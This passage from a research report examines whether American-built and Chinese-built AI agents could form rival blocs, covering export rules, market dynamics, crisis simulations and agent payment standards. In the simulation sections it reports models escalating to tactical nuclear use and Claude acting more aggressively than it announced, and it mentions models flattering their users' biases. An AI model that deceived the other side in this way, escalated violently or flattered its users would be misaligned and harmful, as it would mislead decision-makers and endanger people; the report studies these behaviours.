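
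If the bias persisted with all four changes in place, a buyer would be paying extra to an agent that could offer it nothing in return and whose gain was the buyer's loss. The most likely explanation would then be that the buyer valued agents from its own country for their own sake. Buyers might still doubt what they were told, so the researchers should ask them afterwards how reliable they thought each seller's agent was and how similar to themselves.

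## How blocs could form without any loyalty in the models

Even if the lamp test found no home bias in any model, American-built and Chinese-built agents could end up in separate blocs. The Ohio retailer's agent might treat everyone fairly but never meet a Chinese-built agent, because a law kept such agents out of its market. It might have seen only deals between American-built agents and come to treat those as normal. Or the retailer might have told it to stop contacting Chinese-built agents because those contacts rarely led to a sale.

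### What China's draft export rules cover

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models and agents. The commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), issued the draft with the science ministry and took comments until 15 November. The draft would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict another 26 across AI, biomedicine and solar power, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

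The outright bans on AI technology cover only software that writes and mutates malicious code, models trained on what China classes as core national data, and high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

The restrictions, which would require a licence, reach further. 荣智慧 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, lists the thresholds. A model's core technology would need a licence if the model involves at least 10^26 calculations, has at least 2 trillion parameters or ranks among the world's ten most capable. Agent technology would need one if it passes any of these tests:

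- **Planning:** it breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy, and completes at least 90% of the steps.
- **Teamwork:** it runs at least 60 agents at once, which agree at least 85% of the time and take no more than twice as long as a single agent.
- **Tools:** it works with at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeeds equally often when it has to combine three or more.

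A simple agent that compares five lamp suppliers would probably fall below all three thresholds, but a marketplace's system for running thousands of such agents might meet at least one.

The exemptions matter more for everyday trade. 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints the ministry's answers about the draft. A Chinese company could still let foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website, an online software service or a direct connection from their own programs. It would need a licence to install the model on machines abroad, but the licence would be automatic in lower-risk cases, such as installation on the company's own overseas cloud. So the Zhejiang factory's agent could keep answering the Ohio retailer, and the retailer could keep paying to use Qwen over the internet.

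Technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers is also exempt from the controls. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks in the world's top ten, but 荣智慧 expects the open versions of all three to be exempt. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is about as large but closed, so it would not be exempt.

The October draft is milder than some analysts had feared. By July, Trivium China, a research firm, was saying that Beijing was moving to restrict the spread of its open models abroad, after reported talks between the ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Under the draft, companies that open-source a restricted technology would automatically get a licence, but they would still have to apply for it, which would make it easy for officials to add conditions later.

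One part, in force since 16 October, requires exporters to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or pass control of its owner to a foreign company. 荣智慧 links the new rules to Manus, the developer of a popular agent. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that it would remain independent. Such controls can prevent foreign companies from taking over an agent's developer without stopping foreigners from using the agent.

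The draft also favours China's partners. The ministry promises easier exports among members of the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization for joint work on training, technology sharing or common rules. The ministry says the list targets no particular country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the list as an attempt to protect tools that Beijing considers vital to competing with Washington. Both descriptions could be true of a list that names no country but gives some countries easier access.

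### What American rules cover

The main American limit is on what the government itself uses. In late July, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek, and it made the order public on 19 October (TechSpot, *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*). The order covers DeepSeek's own products and other companies' services built on its models (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*), but exempts private computers and personal use.

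Officials gave reasons that have little to do with political leanings, pointing to servers in China and the chance that Beijing could obtain sensitive data (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*). Those worries are weaker when an American company runs DeepSeek's open weights on its own machines, but the order covers products built that way too. The order will be hard to enforce against such products, because a document-search tool might run on a retrained DeepSeek model under another name, and the agency using it might never find out.

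China could respond with limits of its own. Its commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" against actions that cause substantive harm to China's interests, according to Zhang (2026), *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, in the state-run Global Times. The ministry did not name any measures. If each government answered the other's rule with a broader one, the two countries could separate their agents without either planning to.

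Washington also briefly restricted exports of American models. The 6 July issue of *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from 深圳市商务发展促进中心, a government centre in Shenzhen, listed the withdrawal of the order on Anthropic's core models.

The longer-term American policy is to sell more AI abroad. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, directing the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete export packages. A package includes chips and data centres, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The companies must say which countries they want to sell to, and the government can help with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. They must still obey American export controls.

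Such a package makes American models the easy choice for the country that buys it, but the chips in an American-built data centre can also run Qwen. The buyer would be limited to American models only if the contract, or a condition like the one the State Department attaches to Pax Silica, ruled out Chinese ones.

American developers keep their models out of China as well. OpenAI blocked access from China in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. China's content rules also make it harder for American companies to serve the Chinese public. As a result, many more Americans can use Chinese models than Chinese people can use American ones.

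None of these measures bars an agent from dealing with an agent built in the rival country. They affect which models people own, buy and install, so for now they can produce blocs only indirectly.

### When agents see only their own side

Suppose a group of American allies ran a purchasing marketplace and admitted only American-built agents for two years. Every deal on record would then be between American-built agents. If the marketplace later admitted Chinese-built agents, the existing agents might keep favouring each other.

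Chen found that agents copy favouritism they have watched, which makes this plausible. Extending the finding to a closed marketplace is an uncertain inference, because Chen's agents watched others choose between a member of each group, and nobody in a closed marketplace has that choice. An agent reading the records would see American-built agents treating each other well, and could take that as favouritism or simply as good service.

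Researchers could test this by showing agents one of two sets of 50 past deals before they choose a seller. In one set, only insiders were available. In the other, buyers passed over available outsiders. If both sets led to the same favouritism, a rule that kept outsiders away would be enough to teach agents to avoid them.

Ordinary caution could keep the marketplace closed without any copying. If most buyers told their agents to deal only with sellers that had completed at least 20 sales there, a newly admitted Chinese-built agent couldn't make its first sale to any of those buyers. New American-built agents would face the same barrier, but most newcomers would be Chinese-built because those agents had been excluded for two years. The marketplace could prevent this by insuring a newcomer's first 20 orders or by accepting sales records from elsewhere.

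### When owners keep whatever earns most

Owners adjust their agents, keeping the settings that make money and dropping the rest. This resembles natural selection, which can produce favouritism among individuals that feel no loyalty.

The best-known demonstration, *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006) by Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod, simulated simple agents on a 50-by-50 grid. Each agent had one of four colours, a fixed rule for whether to help neighbours of its own colour, and another for whether to help neighbours of other colours. Each agent started every round with a 12% chance of reproducing. Helping a neighbour lowered the helper's chance by one percentage point and raised the neighbour's by three. Offspring inherited their parent's colour and rules, apart from rare mutations, and settled next to the parent. Each agent had a 10% chance of dying every round, and newcomers with random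 colours and rules kept arriving.

By the end of the 2,000-round runs, 76% of the agents helped only their own colour. If selection had made no difference, 25% would have done so, because the two yes-or-no rules allow four combinations.

Favouritism won because offspring stayed close to their parents. A neighbour of the same colour was usually a relative with the same rules, so helping it helped those rules spread. Agents that helped everyone did well among themselves, but where they met agents of another colour, they often gave help and got none back.

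Markets for agents lack most of these conditions:

- **Neighbourhoods.** A purchasing agent can contact sellers anywhere in the world, while the simulated agents met only the few beside them.
- **Rules tied to colour.** An owner who sees a profitable setting on a GPT agent can copy it to a Qwen agent. A shared label is then a poor guide to shared behaviour.
- **Nothing else to go on.** The simulated agents could see only colour and remembered nothing, whereas a buyer can look up a seller's prices and past deliveries.
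- **Help that costs the helper.** A lamp sale normally benefits both sides, so an agent that refuses one also hurts its own owner.

The type of favour matters too. In the simulation, each act of help took one point from the helper and created three, so a group of helpers was better off as a whole. A discount only moves money from the seller to the buyer. If Claude agents gave each other 3% off, the retailers among their owners would gain exactly what the factories lost, and the factories would have a reason to change the setting. Agents could create savings by trusting each other, for example by skipping a $50 background check on any seller that runs the same model. But a dishonest seller could then switch to that model, or claim to use it, to avoid the check.

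Markets share one condition with the simulation: a model's name and behaviour spread together as sales grow, because the developer gives every copy the same training. If the copies saved their owners money by cooperating with each other, more buyers might choose that model. This would favour model families rather than countries.

Selection can also reward avoidance if the other side refuses to deal. Suppose contacting a seller costs $1 and a completed deal earns $20. Contacting Chinese-built agents then pays as long as more than 5% of contacts lead to a deal, so owners would keep trying under mild discrimination and give up only under a near-total ban. Once they had told their agents to stop trying, few owners would notice when the ban ended.

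### Mixed use pulls the other way

Companies outside China already use Chinese models widely, although large American companies have been slower to adopt them. Chinese open models lead on measures such as downloads and use on OpenRouter. Some companies run agents on them. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen. A month later AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a Qwen-based model for South-East Asian languages.

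Western companies also sell products built on Chinese models. Harvey's legal model is based on Kimi K3, and Perplexity and Cloudflare have built decision models on Qwen. Customers buy these products from an American brand and may not know that the underlying model is Chinese.

These examples don't show what share of the agents at work in any country are Chinese-built. One downloaded model might serve a million customers or never be used, and OpenRouter's users may be unusually keen to save money.

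When a firm uses both American and Chinese models, favouritism between them harms the firm itself. Suppose the Ohio retailer uses GPT to plan its orders and Qwen, which is cheaper, to write to suppliers. If the Qwen agent were slow to cooperate with American-built agents, it would hold up the retailer's own planning agent, and the staff would notice within days. A firm that used only American models might not notice its agents' favouritism for years.

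This also makes it harder to tell whom an agent works for. If half the agents working for American companies run on Chinese models, an agent that refuses to work with agents built on Chinese models will turn away many American companies.

### How much a model's name reveals

Suppose that two rival states, A and B, field equal numbers of agents, and that every agent runs on either an American or a Chinese model. Let *a* be the share of A's agents that run on American models, and *b* the share of B's. An agent that meets an American model can then work out how likely it is that the model works for A:

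P(A | American model) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If 95% of A's agents and 5% of B's run on American models, the probability that an agent running on an American model belongs to A is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05), or 0.95. If the shares are 70% and 40%, the probability falls to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.40), or about 0.64. With no label, it would be 0.50.

The same reasoning works for Chinese models, using the remaining shares. The table gives both results for several patterns of adoption.

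| A's agents on American models | B's agents on American models | Chance an American model works for A | Chance a Chinese model works for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| 70% | 5% | 93% | 76% |
| 70% | 40% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A label helps agents tell the sides apart only while the two sides use different models. If 70% of A's agents and 40% of the other side's run on American models, an agent of A that dealt only with American models would shut out 30% of its own side and let in 40% of the other.

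The second row is probably closest to the present relation between the United States and China, although its figures are invented. American companies can choose models from either country, while few Chinese companies can use American ones. So an American model is a strong sign that an agent's owner is American, but a Chinese model is a weaker sign that the owner is Chinese. Chinese agents that relied on this sign to find their own side would make more mistakes than American agents.

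If one side has many more agents, the label adds less than it seems to. Suppose 70% of A's agents and 40% of B's use American models. Seeing an American model then multiplies the odds that an agent works for A by 1.75 (0.70 / 0.40). If A has four times as many agents as B, the odds are already 4 to 1, and the label raises them to 7 to 1. This increases the probability that the agent works for A from 80% to 88%.

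An agent often has better evidence of whom another agent works for than the name of its model. A price quote from a factory in Zhejiang includes the seller's address, which an agent told to avoid Chinese companies could use. That agent would be sorting sellers by nationality, whichever models they used. Blocs based on who built the agents would require owners to care about the model's name itself, and they have less reason to care the less information it adds.

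### Which changes would matter most

Limiting only government use would have little effect. In the second row of the table, suppose government agencies run 10% of A's agents, with the same mix of models as everyone else. Banning Chinese models in those agencies would raise the share of A's agents that use American models from 70% to 73%. The chance that a Chinese model works for B would rise only from 76% to 78%.

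If a ban covered all of A's companies, every Chinese-built agent would belong to the other side, and owners in A could avoid the other side by avoiding Chinese-built agents. B would not have to change any of its rules.

Rules about suppliers could spread a government ban on DeepSeek into the wider market. The present order covers only what the government itself uses, but agencies might require every company that sells to them to certify that its sales agent doesn't run on DeepSeek. Many of those companies also sell to private customers, and would probably use the same agent for both rather than run two.

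China's exemptions matter because ending either one would make adoption more divided, even if no American rule changed. If Beijing stopped letting foreigners use restricted models over the internet, Western firms without their own copies would have to switch. Ending the automatic licences for new open releases would have a slower effect, because companies could keep using the weights they already had until newer American models made them obsolete.

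Wider use of American models in China would have the opposite effect. If B's share of American models rose from 5% to 40% while A's stayed at 70%, the chance that an American model works for A would fall from 93% to 64%. That would take changes from both sides, since American developers refuse most Chinese customers and Beijing controls which services may open to the public. Cheaper American models would instead make the two sides easier to tell apart, because American companies would switch back from Chinese models while Chinese companies still had little access to American ones.

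## What blocs of agents would mean for escalation in a crisis

In a military crisis between the United States and China, each side would probably use mostly agents built in its own country. The US military uses American models, and China's military has been looking for Chinese ones. An agent that received a message from the other side would already know which state had sent it, so it would learn little from knowing which model wrote the message. Blocs could still raise the risk of escalation if agents treated the sender's model as a further reason for distrust, or if the two sides' agents interpreted the same move differently.

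### What militaries use models for now

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how US Central Command used Claude in the 2026 campaign against Iran. Claude, used through a platform from the American company Palantir, helped generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In May, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to supply models to its most secret networks from one to eight.

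Less is known about China's use. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes procurement records in which the military asked for servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. The congressional committees that examined the records did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

An agent has authority only if it can take an action, such as launching a missile or raising the alert level, without a person's approval, so an agent that ranks targets is only advising. Both governments say that people will keep this authority. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is the American account,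 and neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Each government has made similar statements at home. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly, but defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals". The Chinese military's newspaper says that machines may draft options but a commander decides. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) counted 153 articles making this point in 2025, up from 45 in 2018. Lim also points out that purges have removed many of the experienced commanders whose judgement the policy relies on.

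Advice can become a decision in practice if nobody has time to question it. One officer approving 1,000 targets in a day would have 86 seconds for each, though several officers could share the work. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported the same worry from a hearing in Washington. Kane and Chaudhry add that fluent wording and precise coordinates can make people defer too readily to a recommendation.

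### What models have done in simulated crises

Simulations can help show whether escalation depends on who built a model, on the individual model, or on the country it plays. Early simulations provided little evidence on whether the builder matters. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five American models lead invented nations through scenarios that included cyberattacks and invasions. The models tended to escalate, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports similar results from a later experiment with 12 models, including Qwen 2.5.

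*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), a project led by Benjamin Jensen of the think tank CSIS, asked models to recommend foreign policy decisions. Two American models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and one Chinese model, Qwen2 72B, escalated most, so the split was not between American and Chinese developers. Models also often recommended milder action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

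#### Nuclear games between American models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated 21 nuclear crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. Every turn, both players announced an intended action and privately chose their actual one, from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

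Claude used tactical nuclear weapons (the smaller kind meant for the battlefield) in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the situation. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so other details in those stories may have contributed. Because all three models were American, the games can't show whether a developer's country affects how its models behave, but they show that American models can differ a great deal from one another.

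League and Dawson (2026) found less escalation in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, through a border crisis and avoided war, and did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when Red was instructed to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players could write their own moves instead of choosing from Payne's menu. They therefore cannot say whether the goal, the menu or the models explain the difference from Payne's results.

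#### American and Chinese models on the same questions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compared four American and four Chinese models. Its 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, put different countries in the decision-maker's place. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Each model answered every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

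The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear force ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Both models are Chinese, so Jensen and colleagues decline to attribute the differences to the developers' country. CSIS had earlier warned that Chinese models stood out for their readiness to threaten nuclear use. That is true of GLM and DeepSeek, which made such threats most often, but not of ERNIE.

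The country a model advised mattered at least as much as the model. Averaged over all eight models, the nuclear share was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Without North Korea, the spread between countries was about 10 percentage points, smaller than the 15 points between models. Some of the difference between countries may reflect real policy, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The low American figure differs from the 2025 benchmark, in which models gave the United States more escalatory advice than China. The two tests used different models and questions, so neither pattern reliably predicts what future models will advise.

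The models also gave inconsistent answers to the same prompt. The table shows how often a model's five answers to an escalation prompt were identical, and how often the five included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

| Model | All five answers the same | Nuclear in some answers, not in others |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (US) | 47% | 17% |
| Gemini (US) | 72% | 13% |
| GPT (US) | 47% | 21% |
| Llama (US) | 36% | 20% |
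| DeepSeek (China) | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE (China) | 49% | 17% |
| GLM (China) | 31% | 34% |
| Qwen (China) | 37% | 27% |

The last column averages 30% for the Chinese models and 18% for the American ones. This is weak evidence of a national difference, because 8 of the 70 ways (11%) to divide these eight models into two groups of four give a gap at least as large.

Nuclear use made up less than 2% of every model's escalation answers, far below what Payne found. Part of the gap arises because a game contains many decisions. A model that chose nuclear use 2% of the time, independently each turn, would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games, roughly the average length of Payne's. That is still well below Payne's 64%, so differences in the models, the menu of options or the pressure of facing an opponent must explain the rest.

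None of these tests put an American-built agent on one side and a Chinese-built agent on the other. However, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) has a Chinese model, Qwen, play the United States in a crisis over Taiwan. In the first round, Qwen chose to press allies to limit trade with China, as Claude did. Grok chose to cut semiconductor technology exports to China by 50%, and Gemini by 10%. Qwen's choice is the opposite of what would be expected of a model loyal to China, though one choice proves little.

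### When agents discount reassurance

Suppose a state has moved troops towards a border, and its neighbour's agent puts the chance of hostile intent at 10%. The state then sends a message saying that the troops are on exercise and will leave on Friday. Suppose 90% of peaceful rivals would send such a message, and so would 30% of hostile ones, to hide their plans.

Out of 1,000 such rivals, 900 would be peaceful, and 810 of those would send the message. Of the 100 hostile ones, 30 would send it. So 30 of the 840 messages, or 3.6%, would come from hostile rivals. If the neighbour puts its forces on alert whenever the chance of hostile intent is above 5%, an agent that believed the message would not recommend an alert. An agent that ignored the message because of who built the sender's agent would still put the chance at 10% and recommend an alert.

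The agent would not have to ignore the message completely for the decision to change:

| How the agent treats the reassurance | Chance of hostile intent | Alert? |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the true rates, 90% and 30% | 3.6% | No |
| Thinks 45% of hostile rivals would send it | 5.3% | Yes |
| Ignores it | 10% | Yes |
| Never receives it and takes the silence as a sign | 44% | Yes |

A technical split between the two countries' agents could produce the case in the last row. If a peaceful state's message failed to get through and the receiving agent had not detected that the channel was broken, it would treat the silence as evidence of hostility, because most peaceful rivals send a reassurance and most hostile ones do not. It would rate the chance of hostility far higher than an agent that had received the message and dismissed it.

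The discount changes the decision only when the alert threshold lies between the two estimates. At a threshold of 2%, the neighbour would go on alert whether its agent believed the message or ignored it, and at 20% it would stay off alert in either case.

Some evidence suggests that models discount outsiders in this way. Soffer and colleagues found that models gave less weight to exam answers labelled with another model family's name, although much of this effect disappeared when the models reasoned in writing. The study did not test whether agents in a crisis disbelieve a rival country's models.

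A believable message is especially valuable after an accident. Payne's simulation occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. Both all-out nuclear wars that GPT-5.2 started resulted from these replacements, though it had already chosen extreme moves.

But distrust is sometimes correct. At low stakes, Claude's moves in Payne's games matched its announcements 84% of the time. Once a crisis reached nuclear levels, Claude usually did something more aggressive than it had announced, so an opponent that kept believing it would have been wrong. Disbelieving a threat can also calm a crisis, and Payne found that conflicts sped up when both sides found each other highly credible. Distrust is harmful to the extent that it depends on who built the sender's agent rather than on how reliable the agent's messages are.

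Distrust based on where a model was built might matter most for third countries. A South-East Asian government could use a Qwen-based agent to pass a sincere assurance from Beijing to Washington. American agents that distrusted Chinese-built models might discount the mediator's own judgement as well as Beijing's assurance, even if the mediator had been accurate in every earlier crisis.

### When the two sides read the same move differently

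Agents can also misjudge each other, even without distrust, if they have different thresholds for the same step. Suppose one side's agent recommends an alert when it puts the chance of attack at 5%, while the other side's agent would wait until 20% and assumes that everyone does. When the first side goes on alert, the second agent concludes that the first side either sees a serious danger or is preparing to strike. It then recommends an alert too, which the first agent takes as further evidence that an attack is coming.

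Payne's models made this kind of mistake. When Claude went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude had misjudged its own behaviour, although Claude's reasoning suggested a deliberate strategy. In another game, as a deadline approached, Claude mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakening resolve just before GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

These were misunderstandings between American models. National blocs would make them worse only if models from the same country had similar thresholds and models from rival countries had different ones. Jensen and colleagues' results suggest that Chinese models do not all have similar thresholds. GLM and DeepSeek answered the escalation questions much alike, but ERNIE was far more restrained than either. If China's military used ERNIE, its agents might be more restrained than American ones, but with GLM they might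 be quicker to recommend a nuclear threat.

Agents with similar alert thresholds would not necessarily be safer. Two agents that both recommend an alert at 5% would understand each other's moves, but they could still escalate faster than a pair in which only one has such a low threshold.

Language is another source of mismatch, because the two militaries would probably work in English and Chinese. Jensen and colleagues asked all their questions in English, but they cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese. A model deployed on both sides could therefore have a different threshold for escalation in each language.

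### When allies make the same mistake

Members of a bloc may check a warning with each other and get the same wrong answer. Suppose three allied governments each ask an agent whether radar data show an attack, and each agent gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together once in 8,000 cases (0.05³). If all three agents run on one model and always make the same mistake, they will be wrong together once in 20. A leader who hears three matching warnings may wrongly assume that the agents' errors are independent.

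This danger comes from sharing a model, not a nationality. Jensen and colleagues tested eight models, and 27 of the 28 pairs differed significantly in their answers to the escalation scenarios, so a bloc that used several model families would probably share fewer errors. The Pentagon's move from one cleared supplier to eight therefore helps, and the June memorandum also directs agencies to buy from several companies. An alliance would lose some of that protection if its smaller members all bought the same American package.

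Different models can still make the same mistake if their users share a bias. Liu (2026) reported in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the Chinese military's newspaper had called for action against models that alter facts to fit their users' biases. If analysts in three allied capitals all expect an attack, three unrelated models might each tell them they are right. An agent from outside the bloc whose users expected something else would be a better check, but a bloc that distrusted outside agents would be the least likely to use one.

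### Why blocs might change little

People can bypass their agents and talk to each other directly. After a summit in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, as ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported. A Chinese general can call an American one to explain a troop movement without relying on either side's agent. But human control protects less when an agent's bias is hidden in an estimate. A president who reads that the chance of hostile intent is 10% may not be able to tell that the same evidence, weighed fairly, would give 3.6%.

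The two countries' models also share much of what they learned. Chinese military researchers have trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters review, and *PowerBench* found that American and Chinese models had much the same national biases. Shared training should make it easier for each side's agents to predict the other's, but it could also give both the same flaws. League and Dawson discuss the view of the analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie that models escalate because writing about nuclear strategy contains far more about coercion than about backing down. If so, an agent trained on the same text as its rival would interpret the rival's threat correctly and still respond with a bigger one.

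Finally, the two governments distrusted each other long before they had agents. If American analysts already believed that 45% of hostile rivals would send a reassurance, they would put the risk at 5.3% and go on alert even if their agents had no bias against Chinese models. An agent's bias would change the estimate but not the decision. Blocs would make a difference only if the people in charge were willing to believe the other side and their agents persuaded them not to.

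Blocs of agents are a less certain danger in a crisis between Washington and Beijing than several problems that would remain even if a government removed all national bias from its agents. Goals and deadlines preceded sharp escalation in the simulations, and many models answered differently when asked the same question again.

### Separating blocs from ordinary rivalry

A simulation could isolate the effect of blocs by separating the country where an agent was built from the state it serves. Two invented states would face each other over a border, each with an agent as its adviser. Researchers would pair several American and Chinese model families in every combination, with each model playing both sides in turn. In half the games, but not the rest, the agents would know which country had built the other side's agent.

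Both agents would receive the same history of crises, in which 90% of peaceful states and 30% of hostile ones sent a reassurance. Each would then receive an identically worded reassurance, estimate the chance of hostile intent and recommend for or against an alert. The invented results below illustrate how to interpret the outcome.

| Share of games with an alert | Both agents from one country | Agents from rival countries |
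|---|---|---|
| Builders' countries hidden | 30% | 34% |
| Builders' countries shown | 28% | 44% |

When the models' countries are hidden, rival pairs go on alert 4 percentage points more often, which would come from differences in how the models behave, such as mismatched thresholds. When the countries are shown, the gap is 16 points. Knowing the builder's country therefore adds 12 points, which is the effect of blocs on trust. Researchers could check this by giving some agents false labels. If an American model labelled as Chinese-built caused just as many alerts, the cause would be the label rather than the model's messages.

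To have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point effect, the researchers would need nearly 500 independent games for each of the four figures, or about 2,000 in all. In practice they would need more, because games that use the same model are not fully independent. They should also vary goals and deadlines separately, since either could otherwise hide an effect of blocs or look like one.

Next, they would name the two states the United States and China and sometimes swap their advisers, so that Qwen advised Washington and GPT advised Beijing. If alerts depended on which state sent the message rather than which model wrote it, the cause would be ordinary rivalry between the states.

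In the last stage, people would make the decisions. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, described planned wargames in which American service members would face an AI-controlled adversary. In this stage, officers would read their agent's advice and then decide whether to go on alert. Half would see only the agent's estimate of the risk, and half would also see the rival's original message and the record of how often such messages had been honest. If the second group raised fewer false alarms without missing more real attacks, governments could reduce the danger from biased agents by showing leaders the evidence behind each estimate.

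## Trade and other dealings between agents across borders

In trade, blocs would do most of their damage by preventing good deals. A buyer can choose its sellers, unlike a state's agents in a crisis, which can't choose which rival to listen to. If the Ohio retailer's purchasing agent can't reach a Chinese-built selling agent, or the two fail to agree, the retailer can buy its lamps elsewhere, usually at a somewhat higher price.

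### What two agents need before they can deal

The retailer's agent first has to find the factory's agent. A community group at W3C (2024), the organisation that sets web standards, describes search agents that keep a directory of other agents and what each can do. If the retailer's agent asked for desk lamp makers, a search agent would return a list of sellers' agents to contact.

The two agents then need a common message format that sets, for example, where a message lists the quantity and the delivery port. A shared format matters less than it did for older software, because language models can also bargain in ordinary sentences. But the software that books the order and moves the money still needs exact entries.

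Each side also needs proof of whom the other acts for. The retailer wants to know that the agent offering lamps at $9.80 has the factory's authority to sell at that price. Usually a registrar checks the company and issues a credential, a digital document that the agent can present and others can verify. The credential can prove whom the agent represents and what it is authorized to do without naming the model it runs on.

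Finally, the buyer's agent has to pay and show that its owner approved the spending. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open set of rules for this, according to TechNode Global. OpenAI and the American payment company Stripe have a rival, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which uses single-use encrypted tokens. Payments by agents can go wrong. Caixin's *AI Agents Ignite Global Battle for the Future of Payments* (2026) reports that in February, a trading agent built by an OpenAI engineer lost its memory of a session, misread a post and sent a stranger more than $450,000 in cryptocurrency.

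Few agents complete all these steps alone. Caixin found that people still confirm most final payments. The founder of a cryptocurrency platform called payments between two fully autonomous agents a "completely unexplored wilderness".

### Where American and Chinese standards connect

China's national standard for agents, released in June 2026, covers the steps before payment and introduces its own Agent Interconnection Protocols (AIP). Outside China, developers mostly use the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) and the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

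| What agents need | Mainly outside mainland China | Mainly in mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| A way to find each other | Company directories, such as Visa's | Registration and discovery rules in the national standard |
| A message format | A2A and MCP | AIP, though developers also work with A2A and MCP |
| Proof of identity | Checks by card networks and platforms | Identity codes from registration providers |
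| Payment | AP2 and the Agentic Commerce Protocol | Alipay's Agentic Commerce Trust Protocol |

#### Payment companies have connected the most

Ant International, a Singapore payment company that grew out of China's Ant Group, helped launch AP2. It also works on Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, which covers a purchase from search to after-sales support and is compatible with A2A, AP2 and MCP, as TechNode Global reported. Ant International's Alipay+ service connects more than 40 digital wallets with 1.8 billion user accounts and 150 million merchants, according to Treasury Today. Alipay+'s *Future-proofing wallets for agentic commerce* says the service's own agent protocol works with "mainstream AI agent protocols" but doesn't name them.

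In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International announced common standards for identifying and verifying agents that shop for people, according to The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up* (2026). They call this "know your agent", after banks' "know your customer" checks. Each company will keep its own risk controls, so one network could still reject an agent that another accepts. The companies had only begun developing the framework, according to TechNode's *Ant International, Visa and Mastercard develop Know-Your-Agent framework for AI payments* (2026).

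Some agents have already bought things across these networks. In July, Visa and Lianlian (2026) announced what they called the first live purchase by a business's agent in Greater China. LoopXPay, an agent from the Chinese payment company Lianlian, compared suppliers, ordered a product sample and paid for it, within limits the business had set. Visa has listed LoopXPay in a directory that participating businesses and merchants can use to identify verified agents. Mastercard described an agent in Hong Kong that booked and paid for a ride to the airport.

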